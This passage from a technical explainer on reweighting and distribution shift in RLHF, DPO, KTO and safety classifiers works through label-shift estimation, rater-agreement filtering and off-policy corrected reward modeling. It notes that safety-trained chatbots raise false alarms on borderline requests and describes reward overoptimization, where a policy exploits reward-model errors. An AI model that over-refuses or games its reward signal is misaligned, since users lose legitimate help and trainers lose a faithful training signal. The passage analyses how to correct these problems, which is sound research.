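Safety datasets can have the same flaw. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) learned from 4,950 harmful queries in one collection and 6,000 harmless examples from two general instruction datasets. It could partly separate the two classes by the style of each collection. If its harmless examples include few borderline requests, it may also raise false alarms on such requests, as chatbots do after similar safety training. Lowering the intercept would reduce all the predicted probabilities of harm without teaching the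 classifier to tell borderline requests from harmful ones.

### Class weights for thumbs and ties

Some products collect a thumbs up or down on single responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a policy on such ratings without pairing the responses. For each response, let

$$u=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\right),$$

where $z$ is a reference point based on how far the policy has moved overall. KTO rewards $\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)$ for a response with a thumbs up and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(-u)$ for one with a thumbs down. The developer chooses the class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

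If a response gets a thumbs up from a share $a$ of its raters, its average reward is

$$\big[\lambda_D a-\lambda_U(1-a)\big]\sigma(u)+\lambda_U(1-a).$$

With $z$ fixed, training therefore makes the response more likely if its approval rate $a$ is above the threshold set by the class weights, $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$, and less likely if $a$ is below it.

Suppose 90% of all ratings are thumbs up. When all ratings have equal weight, training favors responses that more than 50% of raters like, including one that 80% like. If the company gives each thumbs down nine times the weight so that thumbs up and thumbs down have equal total influence, the threshold rises to 90% and training discourages that response. Discarding eight of every nine thumbs-up ratings has the same effect.

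For a classifier, the deployment share determines the right correction. In KTO, the right weights also depend on what the company wants to encourage, and the natural shares may not suit that goal. If users are easily pleased, a threshold of 50% approval would encourage nearly every response, while a threshold at the average approval rate would encourage only better-than-average responses. That average can differ by topic. If writing answers average 95% approval and programming answers 80%, a single threshold of 90% would encourage a below-average writing answer with 92% approval and discourage an above-average programming answer with 85%. The company could avoid this by setting the weights separately for each stratum.

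The effect of discarding ties depends on how raters decide that two responses are tied. One common model is a multinomial logit in which ties have their own constant. If the responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probabilities that the first wins, the second wins, or they tie are proportional to $e^{r_1}$, $e^{r_2}$ and $\nu e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}$, where $\nu$ sets how frequent ties are. Dropping ties from this model leaves exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so the scores need no correction.

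In another model, raters call a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls within a fixed margin. If the true score difference is 1 and the margin is 0.69, raters call a tie 27% of the time. Among the remaining labels, the better response wins with odds of 3.7 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, which raises the learned score difference from 1 to 1.31. A company that records ties can fit both models and see which describes its raters better.

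### When the deployment share is unknown

The company may know what share of its training prompts are harmful but not the share in deployment. If label shift holds, the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same in deployment, so the company can estimate the harmful share from unlabeled traffic.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each class to examples of each true class. With two classes, the share of traffic that the classifier flags is

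$$f=\tau\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\tau)\cdot\mathrm{FPR},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=\frac{f-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts it flags. If the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 10%, and the classifier flags 10.8% of traffic, the estimated share of harmful prompts is (10.8 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 1%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations.

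The method works only if the inputs within each class don't change, every class in deployment appears in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The last condition fails if the classifier flags harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate. The classifier's probabilities can be inaccurate, since the method uses only its decisions.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. Their method is an application of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

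1. Correct every output $g(x_i)$ with the current estimate of $\tau$, using the formula for prior correction. The first estimate is the training share.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the $m$ unlabeled prompts. This average is the new estimate of $\tau$.

Suppose the classifier outputs only 0.9 or 0.1, and outputs 0.9 for 10.8% of traffic. Starting from 50%, the estimate falls to 18.6%, then 9.5%, then 6.3%, and eventually settles at 1%. Each round until then increases the likelihood of the unlabeled data.

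Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on data with other class shares. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. Despite these errors, correcting with the estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% for EM and 93.1% for the confusion matrix, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share. The experiment may understate how well the confusion matrix method can work, because they computed the matrix on the training set, where a classifier usually looks more accurate than it is. A company should compute it on held-out examples.

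*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that later studies also favor EM, as long as developers first calibrate the classifier so that its probabilities match observed frequencies. The paper proposes a method that relies on a weaker form of calibration and reports that it outperformed EM on two image datasets.

Both methods become unreliable when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose harmless prompts in deployment are slightly more unusual than those in training, so the false positive rate is 12% instead of 10%. The classifier then flags 12.8% of traffic, and the estimated share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 3.5%. If the false positive rate is 8%, the estimate is −1.5%, which is impossible.

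Random error is also large. With 10,000 unlabeled prompts and a false positive rate measured on 5,000 harmless examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Having people label 1,000 randomly chosen prompts gives a standard error of 0.3 points and doesn't require the label-shift assumption, so a company that can afford those labels should usually prefer them.

### Tests on language models

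Several 2026 studies tested these corrections on language models and text classifiers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had language models judge whether answers were correct and state a probability. They fitted a mapping that made these probabilities more accurate on one task, such as mathematics, then applied it to another. They also simulated pure label shift by changing only the share of correct answers.

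*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) uses classifiers trained on one dataset of emotions in text to label the texts in another. Differences in how common each emotion label is in each dataset explain much of the disagreement between datasets. Two classifiers trained on different datasets labeled the same 2,765 texts, and one found fear in 71% of them while the other found it in 8%, yet they ranked the texts similarly.

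Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options the user supplies. They resampled five labeled datasets to change the class shares. Jev has no known training class shares for a new task, so they started EM from its average predicted probabilities on separate, unlabeled examples.

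*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor that stops coding agents early when it predicts success or failure with high confidence. Cao applied the predictor to agents outside its training data and corrected for each agent's true success rate.

Lower numbers are better in every row of the table. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1.

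| Test | Measure | Uncorrected | True shares | EM | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab, simulated label shift | Brier score | 0.233 | 0.173 | 0.214 | – |
| Afrin and Shihab, new task | Brier score | 0.362 | – | 0.437 | 0.243 |
| Öhman and Koufakou, new dataset | Brier score above that of a classifier trained on the new dataset | 0.112 | 0.055 | 0.122 to 0.125 | – |
| Iqbal and colleagues, hate speech | Calibration error | 0.271 | – | 0.254 | 0.071 |
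| Cao, predicted failures | Confidence minus accuracy | 0.106 | 0.042 | – | – |

Correcting with the true shares helped wherever researchers tried it. EM helped when they simulated the shift, which kept the inputs within each class the same, but it made predictions worse when the task or dataset really changed. A correct answer in mathematics looks different from a correct summary, and such differences can change EM's estimate of how many answers are correct even when the true proportion is the same.

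EM may do better on new tasks in practice than it did here, because Afrin and Shihab gave it only 16 unlabeled answers per task. But a simple recalibration using labels for the same 16 answers cut the Brier score to 0.243. Iqbal and colleagues also found that labels helped far more than EM alone. Their labeled examples came from before the shift, so most of the gain came from correcting errors that Jev already made at the original class shares.

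Correcting with the true label shares does not remove errors that have other causes. In Cao's study, three combinations of agent and predicted outcome still had a gap of at least 0.10 after the correction. Öhman and Koufakou found that classifiers lost 55% of their ability to separate positive from negative texts when applied to a new dataset. Changing the intercept cannot restore that ability, because it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged.

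*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives an example of how a known share can help when label shift holds exactly. Its system answers questions by weighing a supplied context against what the language model recalls from training. Pham and Tran mixed right and wrong contexts for the same questions in fixed proportions and gave the system the share of right ones. It outperformed the best existing method at every mixture, by up to 26 points on a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The system also estimates the reliability of each recalled fact, so the known share does not explain the whole gain.

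### Keeping only the pairs raters agree on

Developers often discard comparisons on which raters disagree, hoping to remove careless labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and a developer keeps a pair only if three independent raters agree. All three choose A with probability $0.6^3=0.216$ and B with probability $0.4^3=0.064$. The developer therefore keeps 28% of such pairs, and A is the preferred response in 0.216/0.28, or 77%, of them, rather than 60%.

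In general, the filter cubes the odds. Under Bradley-Terry, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the filter triples the difference, in this case from 0.41 to 1.22. If $m$ raters must all agree, the filter multiplies the difference by $m$.

| Raters who prefer A | Pairs kept | Kept pairs in which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 75% | 44% | 96% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

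An intercept cannot correct this. If $\Delta$ is the true score difference and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, a first vote for A survives when both other raters also choose A, with probability $p^2$. A first vote for B survives with probability $(1-p)^2$. Filtering therefore adds $\ln\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2}=2\Delta$ to the score difference, by the earlier formula for selection on the outcome. This amount varies by pair and is largest where raters already agree most.

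The filter doesn't change the ranking of responses if Bradley-Terry holds, but it makes the trained policy follow the majority more closely. If A and B were equally likely before training and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy chooses A 69% of the time with the original scores and 92% with the tripled ones. The company can undo this by replacing $\sigma(\Delta)$ with $\sigma(3\Delta)$ in the training loss, or by tripling $\beta$ in either RLHF or DPO. These corrections assume that exactly three raters judged every pair and voted independently. If two clinicians judge each crisis pair and five volunteers judge each writing pair, the filter doubles the score differences for crisis pairs and multiplies them by five for writing pairs.

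The filter also changes the mix of inputs, since it keeps 73% of the pairs where 90% of annotators would prefer the same response, but only 28% of those where 60% would. If the reward model is too simple to fit every pair, training will therefore favor accuracy on the pairs with clearer preferences.

Taking the majority vote of three raters keeps every pair but still exaggerates preferences. A 60% preference becomes 65%, and a 90% preference becomes 97%. These changes multiply the score differences by about 1.5 and 1.6, so dividing by a single factor doesn't reverse them exactly. Training on all the individual votes avoids this exaggeration.

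Whether to filter depends on why raters disagree. If a mathematics answer is clearly correct and one vote in ten is a mistake, keeping only unanimous pairs raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 99.9%. But if 40% of people prefer a formal reply, the same filter discards most of their votes. The company could filter its programming pairs, where tests can settle many disagreements, and keep every vote on tone and advice.

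## Correcting for where the responses came from

Prompt weights, rater weights and prior correction don't correct for the policy that wrote the responses. In RLHF, the company samples responses from its initial policy, has raters compare them, and fits a reward model to the labels. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward responses that were rare in those comparisons. The reward model's scores keep rising, but the quality people perceive can stall or fall, which is called overoptimization.

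*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a covariate shift. The current policy produces a different mix of response pairs than the initial policy did, although raters would still judge any given pair the same way. If the reward model is misspecified, its best fit depends on that mix, so collecting more labels on the initial policy's responses would not solve the problem.

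### Weighting pairs by how the policy has changed

Let $\pi_1$ be the initial policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. The probability that a policy produces a pair and raters label it a certain way is the product of four factors: the prompt's probability, the two responses' probabilities, and the label's probability. The prompts and raters are the same for both policies, so those factors cancel in the importance weight:

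$$w=\frac{\mu(x)\,\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{\mu(x)\,\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The company can compute this weight without new responses or labels, but it needs to know which policy generated each response and with what probability. That requirement rules out most responses from other companies' models.

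Suppose answers are short, medium or long, with true scores of 0, 1 and 0. A crude reward model can only add a fixed bonus for each step in length. Most of the initial policy's informative pairs compare a short answer with a medium one, so the model learns a bonus of 0.31 per step. RLHF with $\beta=0.2$ then produces the following policy:

| Answer | True score | Initial policy | Trained policy | Ratio |
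|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 60% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Medium | 1 | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Long | 0 | 10% | 53% | 5.3 |

A pair with a medium and a long answer gets a weight of 1.1 × 5.3, or about 5.9, and a pair with a short and a medium answer gets 0.25. Refitting with these weights changes the bonus to a penalty of 0.24 per step, which suits a policy that now writes too much. But the weighting reduces precision. By Kish's formula, 10,000 pairs weighted this way give only as much precision as about 960 equally weighted pairs.

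### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues' method repeats this correction in rounds:

1. Sample pairs from the initial policy, label them, and fit an ordinary reward model.
2. Train the policy against the reward model until it has generated 100,000 responses.
3. Compute the weight of every original pair under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same labels with these weights.
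4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts future reward during training. Return to step 2.

In theory the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, but that would be far too expensive. Raw weights are also too variable for language models, because each is a product of ratios over hundreds of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues therefore use

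$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{P_i}{\alpha P_1+(1-\alpha)P_i}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_i$ are the pair's probabilities under the two policies. The mixture in the denominator limits large ratios, and the small exponent pulls all the weights toward 1.

The experiments covered summarizing Reddit posts and writing short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, labeling about 278,000 pairs per initial policy and judging the final policies. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, for all but the largest model, where it was a related algorithm, GRPO. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference answers.

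| Model and task | PPO or GRPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as both labeler and judge, three rounds raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes for the 1B model, compared with 549 for PPO.

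### Whether the weights explain the gain

The method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately in single runs of Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference, and keeping the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Moving the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, but weakening the KL penalty in PPO did not match the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are weak evidence for the corrected reward model, because win rates in the main experiment varied by about 2 to 3 points between runs.

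The flattening exponent of 0.001 casts more doubt on the weights. With $\alpha=0.9$, the ratio cannot exceed 10, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and no pair gains noticeable influence. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. The reward model is therefore retrained on almost the same dataset as before. Ackermann and colleagues compare the exponent to taking a geometric mean over tokens, but for their 106-token chatbot answers that would require an exponent of about 0.009.

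Stronger weights did not clearly help either. In two-round runs with exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no steady trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, although it should have helped if outdated rewards were the problem. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network needs time to recover after each reset.

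The missing comparison is a run that retrains the reward model without weights and keeps everything else the same. It might do equally well, because a second reward model could make somewhat different errors from the first, and the policy would then lose whatever it had gained by exploiting the first model's errors.

The weights have clearer support in a small demonstration, where the researchers used them without flattening. The policy chose a point in a square, and the reward model had only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO improved and then got worse, while three corrected rounds came close to the best possible reward. So the correction can work with a reward model that is far too simple when the ratios are manageable. The language-model results support the procedure as a whole, especially its moving KL reference.

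### Weighted Preference Optimization

DPO has the same mismatch, because its pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Weighted Preference Optimization, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)$. This weighting simulates sampling pairs from the current policy and keeping only those the dataset labels, since each labeled pair would then appear in proportion to this product.

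The formula lacks the denominator of the importance weight. As Ackermann and colleagues show, it is correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response. Otherwise the responses that policy favored count too much, since they are already overrepresented in the dataset. In the length example, the pairs with answers of different lengths would have these shares:

| Pair | Original data | WPO weights | Importance weights |
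|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 67% | 46% | 15% |
| Medium and long | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| Short and long | 22% | 25% | 25% |

The last column matches what the trained policy would produce. WPO moves the data in the right direction but less than halfway. A reward model fitted to these shares would still give longer answers a bonus of 0.09 per step.

WPO needs only the current policy's probabilities, so the company can apply it to responses from unknown or closed models. Zhou and colleagues average the log-probabilities over tokens because the raw products of token probabilities are tiny. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. Without this step, the policy's own responses would get low weights on prompts where many wordings are plausible.

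The WPO paper trained two models on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, and averaged the results of five runs. WPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without its adjustment for token probabilities, WPO reached only 22.0% for Mistral. Adding new responses helped much more than switching from DPO to WPO. With five samples from the initial policy and one answer from GPT-4 Turbo per prompt, DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama, and WPO reached 42.0% and 45.8%. GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the new pairs, so the policy's own samples do not explain the whole difference.

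Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, but weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than DPO. Part of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring rejected answers that the policy would never write. In Ackermann and colleagues' six settings, however, WPO beat DPO in three and did worse in the other three.

### Separating reward error from coverage

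How much a policy's drift matters also depends on how accurate the reward model was to begin with. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound with one factor for each. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution $D_{\mathrm{train}}$, and let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in deployment. The average error in deployment then satisfies

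$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\le C\sqrt{L},\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

The proof rewrites the deployment error as a weighted average over the training distribution, then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 when the training and deployment distributions match, and it grows as deployment concentrates on cases that were rare in training. $C$ is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient.

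For the company's balanced prompts, weighting cut the effective sample size from 8,000 to 4,520, a factor of 1.77. The prompt coefficient is the square root of that factor, $\sqrt{1.77}$, or 1.33. In the length example, the policy coefficient is 1.80. If the reward model's typical error is 0.05, the average error in deployment is at most 0.05 × 1.33 × 1.80, or 0.12. The policy's drift raises this bound more than balancing the prompts does.

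The bound can be too loose to use for real chatbots. The policy coefficient is set by the worst prompt and can grow exponentially with response length. If each token multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.05, a 200-token response gives a coefficient of about 130, and the bound then exceeds the range of the reward. The company also cannot measure $L$ directly, because comparisons do not include true scores.

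The bound is more useful for choosing a remedy. Tang and colleagues note that more preference data can reduce $L$, and that data closer to the current policy's responses can reduce $C$. They do not derive how to divide a labeling budget between the two. Their full theorem adds two errors, one from evaluating on finitely many prompts and responses and one from capping extreme values in the KL penalty.

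### Near-duplicate responses

Even with a fixed policy, some answers may appear in many slightly different wordings. When pooled raters disagree, a reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled opponents, so near-duplicates of one opponent can change the ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of raters, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. On average, raters prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time, and c to a 55% of the time. Adding a copy of c changes the sum of each response's win rates, in which a comparison with itself or an exact copy counts as one half:

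| Response | Original three | With a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy gives response b another opponent that it usually beats, and gives response a another opponent that it usually loses to. The reward model therefore now ranks response b first.

To prevent this, Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in a space of text features. A response's weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The weighted likelihood multiplies the loss for each pair by both weights:

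$$L_w(r)=-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The last term keeps the scores from growing without limit. For example, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, while the third and its near-duplicate have 0.42 between them. The total weight of similar answers barely changes, so the learned scores barely change either. In the voting example, c and its copy would split one share, and a would stay in first place.

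Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates if every pair is compared enough times and raters score similar responses similarly. They also tested it on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three kinds of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art, but with weights the scores stayed about the same. They built this case to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common such reversals are.

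The method is also hard to apply to an ordinary preference dataset, which may have only two responses per prompt. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters, so that each cluster takes part in many comparisons. The weights also depend on the text features and the boundaries of the space, which the company has to choose.

Clone-robust weighting can conflict with importance weighting. If the current policy writes one answer in twenty wordings, importance weights preserve that answer's large share, because they are meant to make the reward model accurate on what the policy writes. Clone-robust weights reduce its share, because they give every region of the feature space equal importance. The company could remove duplicates caused by templates or copying errors, but keep the policy's natural frequencies when it wants the reward model to be accurate for that policy.

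### Choosing better responses at collection

If the company can afford new labels, it can choose which responses to compare before raters see them. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, propose a rule for the stage when a partly trained policy $\pi$ already differs from the reference policy. For half the prompts, both responses come from $\pi$. For the other half, one response comes from each of two variants:

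$$\pi^{+}\propto\pi\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \pi^{-}\propto\pi\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first variant, $\pi^+$, goes further in the direction training has already taken, and the second, $\pi^-$, goes part of the way back. The company can approximate both while generating text by combining the two models' logits (their raw scores for each possible next token). The combination is $(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for $\pi^+$ and $(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for $\pi^-$.

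The reason for this mixture lies in the logistic function. Let $\Delta$ be the score difference that the policy implies for a pair and $\Delta^*$ the true one. The gradient of the DPO loss depends on $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)$, which for small errors is about $\sigma'(\Delta)(\Delta^*-\Delta)$. The gradient of the true RLHF objective depends on $\Delta^*-\Delta$ without the extra factor,

$$\sigma'(\Delta)=\frac{1}{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

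DPO therefore learns too little from pairs with a large implied difference. At $\Delta=3$ the factor is about 5.5 times smaller than at $\Delta=0$. In its exact form, the mixture draws each pair in proportion to $\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\,(2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta})$, and the term in parentheses cancels the factor. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The exact form also requires prompt-specific mixing probabilities and loss weights, which the practical version omits.

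They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from hh-rlhf with $\beta=0.1$. In the iterative setting, the current policy generated a full set of new response pairs before training on them, and in the online setting it generated new pairs at every step. A reward model labeled the pairs and also measured the final reward.

| Sampling rule | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
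| Two from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both settings, before and after subtracting 0.1 times the KL divergence. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. In the online setting, its reward was nearly equal to that of ordinary sampling, and its advantage was mainly a smaller KL divergence. When training started from an overfitted policy, PILAF ended with a reward of −3.54 and a KL divergence of 26.5, compared with −3.95 and 39.9 for ordinary sampling.

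PILAF requires about 1.5 times as much computation to generate each pair, but no extra labels. It was compared with a weaker form of best-against-worst pairing, which used the policy's own implied scores to choose the best and worst answers. Feng and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs and used no human raters, so it is uncertain how much labeling PILAF would save in practice.

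A company that adopts the rule should log which variant wrote each response and the probability of every token. It can then compute importance weights for the same pairs after the policy has changed. But no weight can recover responses that the sampler could never have produced, and Feng and colleagues used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step.

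## Whether weights still work in large neural networks

Prompt weights, rater weights and off-policy weights all change how much each pair counts in the training loss. This matters when a model cannot fit some pairs without getting others wrong. A large neural network may be able to fit every label in its training data and so avoid this trade-off. If it trains for long enough, it tends toward a solution that does not depend on these weights.

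Such a network can still be wrong about new prompts, and the company may be relying on the weights to prevent those errors on its most common prompts. It therefore needs to know how soon the weights lose their effect.

### How a weight loses its effect

Suppose raters always agree within a stratum, and the reward model learns one score difference $\Delta$ per stratum. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening $\Delta$. Once $\Delta$ is large, the gradient from a pair with weight $w$ is about

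$$w\,e^{-\Delta}=e^{-(\Delta-\ln w)}.$$

Weighting a pair by $w$ adds a fixed $\ln w$ to a difference that grows without limit. In the company's weighted dataset, an everyday pair counts 60 times as much as a crisis pair, so the everyday difference ends up $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$ higher than the crisis difference. The table shows both differences under gradient descent with very small steps.

| Relative training time | Everyday difference | Crisis difference | Crisis as a share of everyday |
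|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 18 | 5 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 2,600 | 10 | 5.9 | 59% |
| 58 million | 20 | 15.9 | 80% |

Early on, the model has learned the everyday preference and almost nothing about crises. The imbalance then fades, but extremely slowly.

In a real network, the pairs share parameters. As all the score differences grow, the pairs with the smallest differences supply nearly all of the gradient. The model approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest difference as large as possible for a given size of the parameters. That solution depends on which pairs are in the dataset, but not on their weights or on how many copies of each it contains. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that weighted linear models approach it at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, the same rate as unweighted ones. The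 weights change the speed only by a constant factor.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

The concern dates from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019), which trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photos of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), that share had no clear relation to the weights. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, after a majority vote over nine runs to reduce random variation. Runs that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%.

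The networks fit the training images perfectly but reached only 80% to 85% accuracy on test images. Weighting could have redistributed the many test errors, but it did not.

Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognize paraphrases. With extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 epochs to fade, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

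These experiments weighted classes, whereas prompt weights correct a covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the class-weight experiment, in which the effect of the weights faded by about epoch 230, and added a test with covariate shift. Every model in the added test stayed near 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, so it provides little evidence about weighting.

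### What the later theory proves

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

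$$-\eta\sum_i q_i\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $q_i$ the current weight of example $i$, $x_i$ its features, $y_i$ its label and $f(x_i)$ the prediction. Whatever the weights, the parameters move only in directions that combine the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that the parameters can reach this way fits every label. Weighted and unweighted training both end there, although they take different paths.

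Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide neural networks trained under squared loss behave almost the same way with or without weights. They also show that a penalty on parameter size helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If training error still falls below $\epsilon$, predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

These proofs assume very wide networks and very long training. For logistic loss without a penalty, the proof covers only linear models. The theorems therefore describe what weighted training eventually converges to, but fine-tuning a language model may stop well before that point.

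Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyze what happens before that point. Their simplified network learns the distinctions between classes one at a time, and the distinctions between common classes come first. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between the first and last distinctions, relative to the time needed for the first, is

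$$\sqrt{R}-1\ \text{ without weights},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{2(R+1)}}{\sqrt{R}+1}-1\ \text{ with weights}.$$

For $R=10$, weights reduce the delay from 2.16 to 0.13, and the weighted delay never exceeds 0.41. The weighted and unweighted versions end at the same solution. In a small test with handwritten digits and $R=10$, the unweighted network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only around step 183. The weighted network had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

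The company, by contrast, has a balanced dataset. Its weights restore the natural imbalance, so they would delay learning about crises, as in the table above.

### What carries over to preference training

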